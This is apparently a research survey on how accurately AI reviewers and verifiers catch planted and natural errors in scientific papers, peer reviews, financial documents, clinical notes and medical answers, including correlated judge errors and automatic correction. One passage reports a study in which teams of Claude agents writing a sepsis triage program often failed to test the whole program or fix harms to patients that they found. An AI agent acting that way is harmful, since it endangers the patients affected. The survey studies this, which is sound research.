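GPT-5.5 with high reasoning wrote about 51 comments per paper, of which about 7 identified a planted error. Nobody checked whether the other 44 were real faults in the original papers or false alarms, so the test can't show how much of a reader's time they would waste. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 wrote 192 more comments across the ten papers but caught five fewer errors, although a difference of five errors could be chance.

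The score of 71 also depends on how hard the planted errors were to catch. The models caught nearly all the errors in the first version, so the author wrote subtler ones and began deleting text as well as changing it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that the analysis needed. An AI judge then decided which comments matched a planted error, and the author checked only some of its decisions.

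In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test on 24 papers from eight fields, including mathematics, econometrics and genomics. The best combination, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. The two studies planted different errors, so the close match with 71 is partly luck. Reviewer3 did poorly in both studies, catching 26.5% here, in part because it makes only a few high-priority comments per paper.

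| Kind of planted error | GPT-5.5, one prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change in a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

OpenAIReview helped most with errors that readers can recognise only from context. It hardly helped with flipped signs or wrong subscripts, more than half of which still went undetected. A whole-document reviewer therefore doesn't replace recalculating the numbers.

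Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. The scoring would have penalized a reviewer that rightly ignored the doubtful ones. However, language models wrote and screened the errors, which may make them easier for other language models to spot.

An AI reviewer can also notice an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. An error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness. The best system caught 27%, and some of the errors counted as missed were in its working log. That system runs on a small, 8-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might do better.

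### The effect of the model and the prompt

Zubeldia and colleagues, whose numerical checks appeared in the previous section, planted 357 errors of four types in their 30 papers. They first gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report, then a 978-line prompt.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long prompt |
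|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

An organisation that simply asks a chatbot to review a document might therefore catch anywhere from a tenth to three fifths of these errors, depending on the model. Two small open models that other researchers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in each set of papers.

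Errors in how a paper described its sources were especially hard to find. On the astrophysics papers, models that read only the paper itself caught at most 22% of them. Skepthical, which has to download and read the cited papers, caught 47%. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did, and it caught at most 27%. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 58% with the long prompt alone, probably because their training data covered that literature better.

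Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies of the papers. Their "false-positive rate", which is the share of flags that were wrong rather than the false-alarm rate, was below 10% for most systems. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers, about 7 per paper, and 2.8% of the flags were clearly false.

The share of flags that were false varied widely by kind of comment. Among the stronger systems, 3% of the flags on general issues were false, compared with 30% of the flags on mathematics in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning. A reader who is short of time can reasonably start with the general comments and treat an alleged mathematical mistake as a suspicion. These figures exclude ambiguous flags, and AI panels judged many of the flags.

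### Flags on published papers

*To Err Is Human* has stronger evidence on precision, because people read every flag. The researchers built their checker on GPT-5 in 2025. A first call to the model looks for mistakes in a paper, and a second call rechecks each one and drops any it classifies as a false alarm. The checker covers only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that doesn't match the text, and ignores the choice of method.

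The researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags on 60 papers, a precision of 83.2%. Recall was 60.0% on the 90 errors they had planted.

| Where the planted error was | Recall |
|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |

Such a report gives the reader about five flags per paper, four or five of them correct. If recall on natural mistakes is also 60%, the AI reviewer misses about three mistakes per paper.

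Precision is this high partly because small mistakes are common in these papers. The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers scanned, and all 60 papers in the precision test had at least one flag it marked as potentially serious. The same checker would have lower precision on cleaner documents. The people who judged the flags also built the checker.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers rated 86 of the 263 as potentially serious and the checker rated 76 that way, but they agreed on only 62, so someone who read only the checker's serious flags would miss 24 of the 86. In one serious mistake, a paper described a dataset of about 300,000 pairs of texts as having 30 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training, which it could not do with a company's private figures.

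Nguyen and colleagues run OpenAIReview as a public website with Claude Opus 4.6, which provides some evidence from ordinary users. It produced 27,587 comments in 1,360 reviews, or about 20 per review. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, liking 407 and disliking 283, so the votes are a poor estimate of precision. An AI judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable requests for more detail. It rated another 63 as correct, so a dislike doesn't prove that a comment was wrong.

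In a comparison of human and AI reviews of 70 conference papers, humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI reviewers focused on technical details and individual claims, so a person who reads only their comments may overlook whether the work was worth doing.

### How many flags a person has to read

Peer reviews are deliverables too, and they can misstate the paper they discuss. Lin and colleagues tested two checkers on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained a false claim. The two checkers leave a reader with very different amounts of work.

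| | Specially trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% (20 of 20) | 85% (17 of 20) |
| False-alarm rate | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Reviews the reader has to check | 272 | about 20 |
| Reviews checked per error found | 13.6 | about 1.2 |
| Errors left in unflagged reviews | 0 | 3 |

The trained model finds three more errors than Claude, but people have to read about 250 more reviews to find them, or 84 for each extra error. That may be worthwhile if a false claim could get a good paper rejected, but few conferences have enough volunteers to do it. Because the sample has only 20 errors, the trained model's true recall could be as low as 83%, and Claude's could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

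The training helped much less on real reviews than on planted errors. On one set of reviews with planted errors, it raised Qwen3-32B's F1 from 0.62 to 0.90. On the real reviews, recall rose from 95% to 100%, a difference of one error, and the false alarm rate fell from 29.5% to 22.1%. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. In a separate sample of 200 flags on real reviews, experts confirmed only 11.

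Readers often have a fixed amount of time, so a checker can also rank the comments and show only the most suspicious few. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, designed a checker for this. One reviewer, for example, complained that the authors had tested their method only on a model called Gopher, although the paper also contains results for another model. PremiseCheck handles such a comment in three steps:

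1. GPT-5.5 rewrites the comment as up to six explicit statements, without seeing the paper. One might be "The paper reports results only for Gopher."
2. A cheaper model, which returns a probability instead of text, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. It reads the paper for this.
3. The comment gets the score of its least likely statement, since one false statement is enough to make it wrong.

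The alternative to PremiseCheck is a holistic judge, here GPT-5.5, which reads the paper and the complete comments. Both methods ranked comments only moderately well. When they checked all the comments on a review together, PremiseCheck had an AUROC of 0.69 and the holistic judge 0.68 (guessing would score 0.5).

Song and colleagues then simulated a person who reads only the three most suspicious comments on each paper about language technology. Among papers with at least one false comment, the top three included a false one in 40% of cases when PremiseCheck ranked the comments and in 29% when the holistic judge did.

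Most of the individual flags would also be wrong. About 4.8% of the comments were false. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck ranked as most suspicious, so roughly 10% to 14% of those flags were right. Each flag comes with the statement that the paper seems to contradict, so the reader can look up one point instead of rereading the paper. These statements can also be wrong. In a sample of false alarms on the language-technology reviews, 58% arose because the rewriting step had added to or distorted what the reviewer wrote.

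### Business and legal documents

Like scientific papers, business reports are often long, mix text with tables, and use evidence to support a conclusion. But a paper usually describes its own data and methods, whereas the evidence for a business recommendation may be in a spreadsheet that the AI reviewer never receives. A contract also has to comply with laws that it doesn't quote. Recall on contradictions may carry over from papers fairly well, but recall on unsuitable methods probably carries over less well, because models are trained on many papers about research methods and nothing about how a particular company collects its figures.

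FinED-Bench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests how well models find errors in business documents. It contains 973 Chinese financial documents, including research reports and contracts, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors take only general knowledge to spot, such as a date of 30 February. Others take financial knowledge, such as a confusion of two financial ratios. The hardest take reasoning across the document, such as two clauses that contradict each other. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the seven general and two financial models tested, and the study also included a human baseline.

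| Kind of error | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8% | 39.2% | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning | 57.4% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind than people did, but about seven in ten of its flags for reasoning errors were wrong. A flag counted as correct only if it quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had generated the planted errors.

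F1 fell from 40% to 17% as the documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,200 words. All the models in this test are old, and newer ones would very likely do better, but they may not match the 83% precision from published AI papers. When Panda tested newer models on company accounts, several flagged every clean statement.

### Why omissions are hard to find

A language model relates the words in its input to one another, and a deleted sentence leaves no words to relate to. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models notice deletions in an easy setting, where they saw an original text beside an edited copy and were asked what was missing. According to Fox and colleagues, the models' F1 was between 86% and 99.5% for inserted text and an average of 56.9% lower for deleted text. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but a reviewer of real work can't do that without already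 knowing where the gaps are. The benchmark didn't include legal or medical texts, or subtler omissions such as missing evidence.

Fox and colleagues studied omissions in clinical notes, which can be checked against the transcript of the consultation. An AI judge asked whether each note was faithful to the transcript flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete ones. When also asked to check for missing information, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. The added instruction made it flag more notes of both kinds but did not make it much better at telling them apart.

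An AI reviewer can look for omissions by checking the work against a list of required content. In one pipeline for medical notes, a model first lists the medically important facts from the transcript alone, about 39 per note. A second call removes weak or duplicate items and grades the rest by importance. The pipeline then checks whether the note contains each fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

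In one part of the test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while an average score caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average.

A model can also list the facts and then check them in response to a single prompt. With enough room to reason, this method caught 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and had a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents per note, a tenth of the pipeline's cost when each consultation has one note. But it returns only a score, not the missing fact as the pipeline does, so the reader has to search the whole transcript.

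The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 notes, on the assumption that 200 have an omission.

| Method | Notes with an omission caught (of 200) | Complete notes flagged (of 800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight plain AI judges | 17 | 52 | 24% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 135 | 407 | 25% |
| Pipeline, critical facts only | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 74 | 50 | 60% |

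The 25-item checklist catches the most omissions, but its flags are barely more accurate than picking notes at random, which would be right 20% of the time. A good note leaves out many minor details from the conversation, and a checklist that includes them counts each missing detail as a fault, so a checklist works best when it lists only facts the note must include. When Fox and colleagues extended the pipeline's rule from critical facts to those of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

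Both of the better methods still miss most omissions, though they catch a larger share of the critical ones. The single prompt caught 58.9% of critical omissions and the pipeline 39.7%. The cut-offs for flagging a note also have to be reset for new material. The single prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, so on real notes from commercial AI scribes, it would flag 44% of those without a confirmed fault.

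Outside medicine, there is often no transcript to make the list from, but some of it can come from rules and the document itself. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of contract checking, counts a missing term as an omission if another part of the contract refers to it or if US law requires it. A program can look for both kinds of omission. A checklist for psychology papers could include a check for the authors' statement that they reported every measure, which would cover one of the seven omissions that no system found. But a standard checklist could not cover a flaw specific to one study, or name the decision that controls the case in a particular legal brief.

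## Combining several checks and correcting errors automatically

Checks that look for different faults are worth running together, since a program that recalculates tables to find wrong totals will miss invented references that a reference checker could catch. The gain is harder to predict when two checks look for the same fault, as when two AI judges both compare a report with its sources. It then depends on the rule for combining their flags and on how often the two make the same mistakes.

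### Two rules for combining flags

Under an "either" rule, a claim gets a flag if at least one of two checks flags it, so an error slips through only if both checks miss it. If the checks have recalls r₁ and r₂ and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). This gives

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

False alarms grow in the same way. With false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

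Under a "both" rule, a claim is flagged only if both checks flag it. Recall is r₁ × r₂ and the false-alarm rate is f₁ × f₂. Both rates fall, but the false-alarm rate usually falls much more proportionally because it started lower.

In the invented draft, 40 of the 1,000 claims are false, and the check has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A second check has the same rates and errs independently of the first. Under the "either" rule, which flags a claim if at least one check does, recall rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% and the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Under the "both" rule, which flags a claim only if both checks do, recall falls to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

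These results assume independence, which real checks rarely have. If the source gives a date only in an obscure footnote, both checks may miss it for the same reason. The correlation φ expresses how strongly the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if two checks with equal recall miss exactly the same errors. The chance that both miss an error then becomes

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + φ × √(r₁(1 − r₁) × r₂(1 − r₂)).

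The table compares independent checks with checks whose correlation is 0.39, for both misses and false alarms. The 0.39 figure is the average correlation in a study, described below, of nine AI judges.

| Rule | Real errors flagged (of 40) | Correct claims flagged (of 960) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Either, independent | 38.4 | 182.4 | 17% |
| Either, φ = 0.39 | 35.9 | 148.7 | 19% |
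| Both, independent | 25.6 | 9.6 | 73% |
| Both, φ = 0.39 | 28.1 | 43.3 | 39% |

Correlation makes two checks behave more like one. Under the "either" rule, the second check finds about 4 more errors instead of 6. Under the "both" rule, 43 false alarms remain instead of 10, which is a serious drawback if the second check was meant to reduce them.

Some errors may also be undetectable by any check of a certain kind. Suppose 6 of the 40 errors are omissions that neither check can detect. Each check still misses 8 errors, including these 6. Even if the other misses are independent, the second check adds only about 2 errors to those caught. Ten more checks of the same kind could not raise recall above 34 out of 40, or 85%.

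### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

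Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. Shared errors affect AI judges because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves. All these models are now old, but if shared errors have kept rising with accuracy, newer models may share even more of them.

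The 60% is how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It does not mean that two verifiers miss 60% of the same errors. A verifier that must accept or reject a claim can be wrong in only one way, so the useful figure is how often two verifiers are wrong about the same claim.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges:

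effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With more judges at the same correlation, the effective number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. The nine gave the same label to 319 items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong.

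The test may exaggerate the problem because it deliberately includes items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings that a minority of annotators also chose. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect elsewhere. Ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

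At first glance, newer models share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether a research report or a coding agent's log meets a specific requirement, using human labels for 2,458 such decisions as the answer key. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs.

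Verifiers with independent errors would overlap even less than the published 16%. If two such verifiers are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, they share about 10 errors, or 5% of the 190 items that at least one gets wrong. If the published 16% is the same ratio, it corresponds to about 28 shared errors, nearly three times as many. The two still don't share most of their errors, so a second verifier is worth having, but the independence formula overstates its value.

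The three models also erred in different directions. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one. An organisation that pairs two models therefore can't assume that the stricter one will stay stricter on other material.

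Asking the same model repeatedly has more limited benefits. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over several answers from one model improved its verdicts, but the gain levelled off after three to five votes because voting can't remove errors that the model repeats. Putting several requirements into one prompt saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the long coding logs, every tested model did worse when judging four or five requirements at once, often by more than ten percentage points.

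### A fresh session or a different model

An organisation that wants a second AI review can open a new session with the model that wrote the draft, or give the draft to another company's model. Song (2026) compared these options in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 works in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them in 900 sessions.

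A fresh session made little difference by itself. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not reliably better than Claude's score in a fresh session, and the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%.

The combined results are more interesting, because the models found partly different errors.

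| Reviews | Planted errors found (of 150) |
|---|---|
| Claude, one fresh session | 56 |
| GPT-5.4, one session | 64 |
| Claude, two fresh sessions | 64 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, one session each | 85 |
| Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one session each | 87 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, 21 more than Claude alone found with the same number of reviews. If the two models' misses were independent, their miss rates of 94/150 and 86/150 would give a combined detection rate of 1 − (94/150 × 86/150) = 64%, or 96 errors. The pair found 11 fewer because the models caught many of the same errors. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected under independence. Adding a third model caught only two more errors.

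The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing these works rather than from using a different model. On the 29 works where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also reanalysed public data from an older test and found no detectable advantage for mixed pairs.

The exact numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table uses the highest count. Across all rounds, the mixed pair found between 67 and 85 errors and the Claude pair between 45 and 64. The program that matched findings to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some errors Claude found, because Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-round reviews in English.

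The best choice of reviewer may depend on the kind of work. Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 on the code it had written. On the tutorials, every set-up with an outside model beat every set-up with Claude. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Outside reviewers also introduce false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms in the experiment seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly when it flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A model with older training data could make the same mistake when reviewing a report about a new product.

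### Agents that review each other's work

Adding reviewers can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had teams of Claude agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and eight wrote parts of the program. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

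With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The researchers tried three forms of review: a separate reviewer for each programmer, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the five models.

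The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. This may have worked best because, in the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, or to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. On this task, differences in how often agents tested the program, found the harm and fixed it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

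The study measured choices about safety, so it can't show how many factual errors mutual review would catch. But a deliverable can have the same problem if one check covers the references, another recalculates the tables, and none tests whether the conclusion follows from them.

### A sensitive check followed by a precise one

Checks can also run in sequence, with the second reading only what the first flagged. An item stays flagged only if the second check flags it too, as under the "both" rule. This saves money because the more expensive model reads only a small part of the material.

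Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, used this design to evaluate an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Three language models each answered 2,989 questions under three different prompts, using guideline passages known to be relevant. Lynx-70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, read every answer. It was sensitive but imprecise, and between 43% and 64% of its flags were wrong, depending on the model and prompt. GPT-5 then reread each flagged answer and sorted the problem into one of several categories:

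- a contradiction of the passages
- a medical claim that the passages don't support
- an omission
- a refusal to answer
- an unclear case

Only contradictions and unsupported claims counted as hallucinations. For Gemma 4, the model that runs in the finished app, Lynx flagged about 170 answers under the original prompt. GPT-5 confirmed 79 of these as hallucinations (51 contradictions and 28 unsupported claims) and classified most of the others as omissions or refusals. The confirmed hallucination rate was therefore 2.6% of all answers, and GPT-5 checked only about one answer in 18.

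To estimate how many hallucinations this process had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check a sample of 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt. Projecting the results to all answers raised Gemma 4's estimated hallucination rate from 2.6% to 19.1%. If that is right, the two passes caught only about one hallucination in seven. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which wrote the longest answers, the estimate under one prompt rose from 1.0% to 96.0%.

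Ren considers the higher estimates unreliable because GPT-5 penalised sound medical detail that was missing from the three supplied passages. That is plausible, since longer answers contain more such detail. But Ren's own definition also counts medical claims that go beyond the passages as unsupported. It is therefore safer to read the 2.6% as a minimum, and the share of errors the whole design catches remains unknown.

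The correlations measured by Kohli and others cast doubt on Ren's further argument that GPT-5 shares no blind spots with the other models because it belongs to a different family.

### An audit of a complete pipeline

In their cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues tested a pipeline that drafts, checks and corrects answers, and compared its decisions with human judgement. They wrote 160 questions about four European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each from memory in six or seven sentences, and GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims. For each claim, a search retrieved five guideline passages, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any refuted claims, and the cycle repeated up to three times.

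The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 runs (160 × 4 × 3). On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The researchers checked them all by hand, and an internist confirmed the real hallucinations.

| What the flag pointed to | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 46.9% |
| A correct claim that the verifier misjudged | 235 | 38.8% |
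| A claim that another source supports | 50 | 8.3% |
| A claim that follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the search method. It was highest when the search covered only the guideline section the question came from, which is realistic only if the user can name the section. Counting everything the verifier flagged as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number.

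#### Three runs and the independence formula

The researchers grouped flags that concerned the same error in different runs, which reduced the 284 flags to 59 distinct hallucinations. A single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of them on average, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. If three checks are independent and each has recall r, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − r)³. Applying this formula to the published counts gives values very close to the measured results.

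| Search method | One run, average | Three runs, measured | Three runs, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | 35.6% | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Short passages | 37.9% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| Short passages, right guideline only | 37.9% | 72.9% | 76.0% |
| Short passages, right section only | 41.2% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer for each run, so the close match with the formula reflects variation between drafts as well as between verdicts. It doesn't show that repeated checks of the same text give nearly independent results. If the model gave a wrong threshold in one answer and the right one in the other two, the error counted as missed in two runs even though those answers didn't contain it. Checking one finished draft three times would probably catch fewer additional errors than these runs suggest.

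The recall figures are also too high, because the 59 hallucinations include only errors that some run had flagged.

Agreement between search methods was moderately useful for identifying hallucinations. Of the distinct claims that the verifier flagged under all four methods, 56% were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Requiring at least three methods to agree gave a precision of 51% and kept 64% of the known hallucinations.

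#### A second judge

Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 refuted claims and a sample of 300 supported ones, using the same prompt and passages. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of the claims. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.505, a moderate value. GPT-5.4's verdict differed from GPT-4.1-mini's on only 11 of the 300 supported claims, but on 223 of the 606 refuted ones.

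GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations and 149 of the 322 other flags. A "both" rule would therefore have lost 18% of the real hallucinations and raised precision from 47% to 61%.

The improvement is small because the two verifiers' false alarms were strongly correlated. GPT-5.4 refuted fewer than 4% of the claims that the first verifier had accepted, so if its false alarms had been independent, it would have confirmed about a dozen of the 322 other flags instead of 149. The shared passages are one likely cause, since a passage about the wrong group of patients can mislead both models. A second verifier that runs its own search might make fewer of the same mistakes, but the study didn't include one.

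#### Errors among the accepted claims

The internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found 5 errors. The sample included all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and 3 of these were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Disagreement between the verifiers was therefore a strong warning sign and is useful for choosing which claims to send to a person. After correcting for the extra disputed claims in the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

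All five errors were close to the correct answer rather than invented. For example, two answers put the threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Masimov and colleagues believe that a simple program comparing numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five. Such a program and a language model would probably miss mostly different errors.

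Projected to all 14,274 accepted claims, the 3.2% comes to 452 missed errors, with a range of 95 to 963. This allows another estimate of the verifier's recall, although Masimov and colleagues did not publish this calculation. The 284 detected hallucinations and the 452 missed errors come from the same 1,920 runs, and both totals count an error again each time it recurs, so adding them makes sense:

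recall = 284 / (284 + 452) = 39%.

Recall would be 75% at one end of the range and 23% at the other. It is unclear from the paper whether the total of 14,274 claims includes those marked unverifiable. If it does, the estimate would be less reliable, because the internist's sample came only from supported claims.

The 39% lies within the single-run range of 35.6% to 41.2%, but this is partly a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. Including the 452 errors the verifier missed, about 5% of all claims were wrong, and the verifier flagged about 2.3% of the correct ones. More than half of its flags were wrong despite this low false-alarm rate, because real errors were rare and it missed most of them.

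### When correction introduces errors

After the rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error that the verifier was still flagging. This figure leaves out wrong claims that the verifier had accepted, so it greatly underestimates the share of answers that still contained errors. If most of the estimated 452 missed errors stayed in the answers, there would be nearly one for every four answers, or one for every twenty at the low end of the range.

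Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 hallucinated claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. Those answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the number of hallucinated claims fell about sixfold. The verifier also still marked 27 correct claims in the final answers as false.

Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors, or 35%. This can happen when the verifier refutes a correct claim. For example, an answer might give the right dose limit for adults, but the search retrieves a passage about children. The verifier refutes the adult limit based on that passage, and the rewriting model replaces it with the limit for children. The verifier then accepts the new answer because it matches the passage.

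The next table shows what happened to the distinct claims that the verifier refuted, except those that matched another source or another version of a guideline.

| Outcome | Real hallucinations (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim became weaker or vaguer | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim stayed unchanged | 1 | 12 |
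| Verifier still refuted it at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome varied between runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 38 of the 59 hallucinations (64%) but turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors. It also made another 17 correct claims vaguer, which does not reduce accuracy but can remove detail that a doctor needs. The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of runs, but a claim can go unrefuted because it is correct, has become too vague to refute, or contains an error that the verifier missed.

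A pipeline could reduce this harm by rewriting a claim only if two verifiers refute it. In 45.5% of 44 examined cases where correction had caused harm, GPT-5.4 would not have flagged the claim. However, the 18% of real hallucinations that GPT-5.4 did not confirm would stay uncorrected unless a person dealt with them.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair an unsupported claim, using 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged. The first deletes the claim. The second replaces the claim with the most similar text from the source, or deletes it if the replacement fails a further check. The third uses the small model Qwen-2.5-7B to rewrite the claim, tries source text if the rewrite fails the check, and deletes the claim if that fails too. The check rejects new text that contains numbers, dates or names missing from the source,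 and runs the verifier again.

Deletion removed both the woman's arrest date and her prison term, although only the date was unsupported. The other two methods removed the date and kept the prison term.

Three AI judges then decided whether each answer still contained unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | By Llama-3.1-70B | By Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
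| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content but removed the most text, while rewriting left the most such answers and removed the least text. A score based only on unsupported content favours deletion, since an empty answer would score perfectly. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

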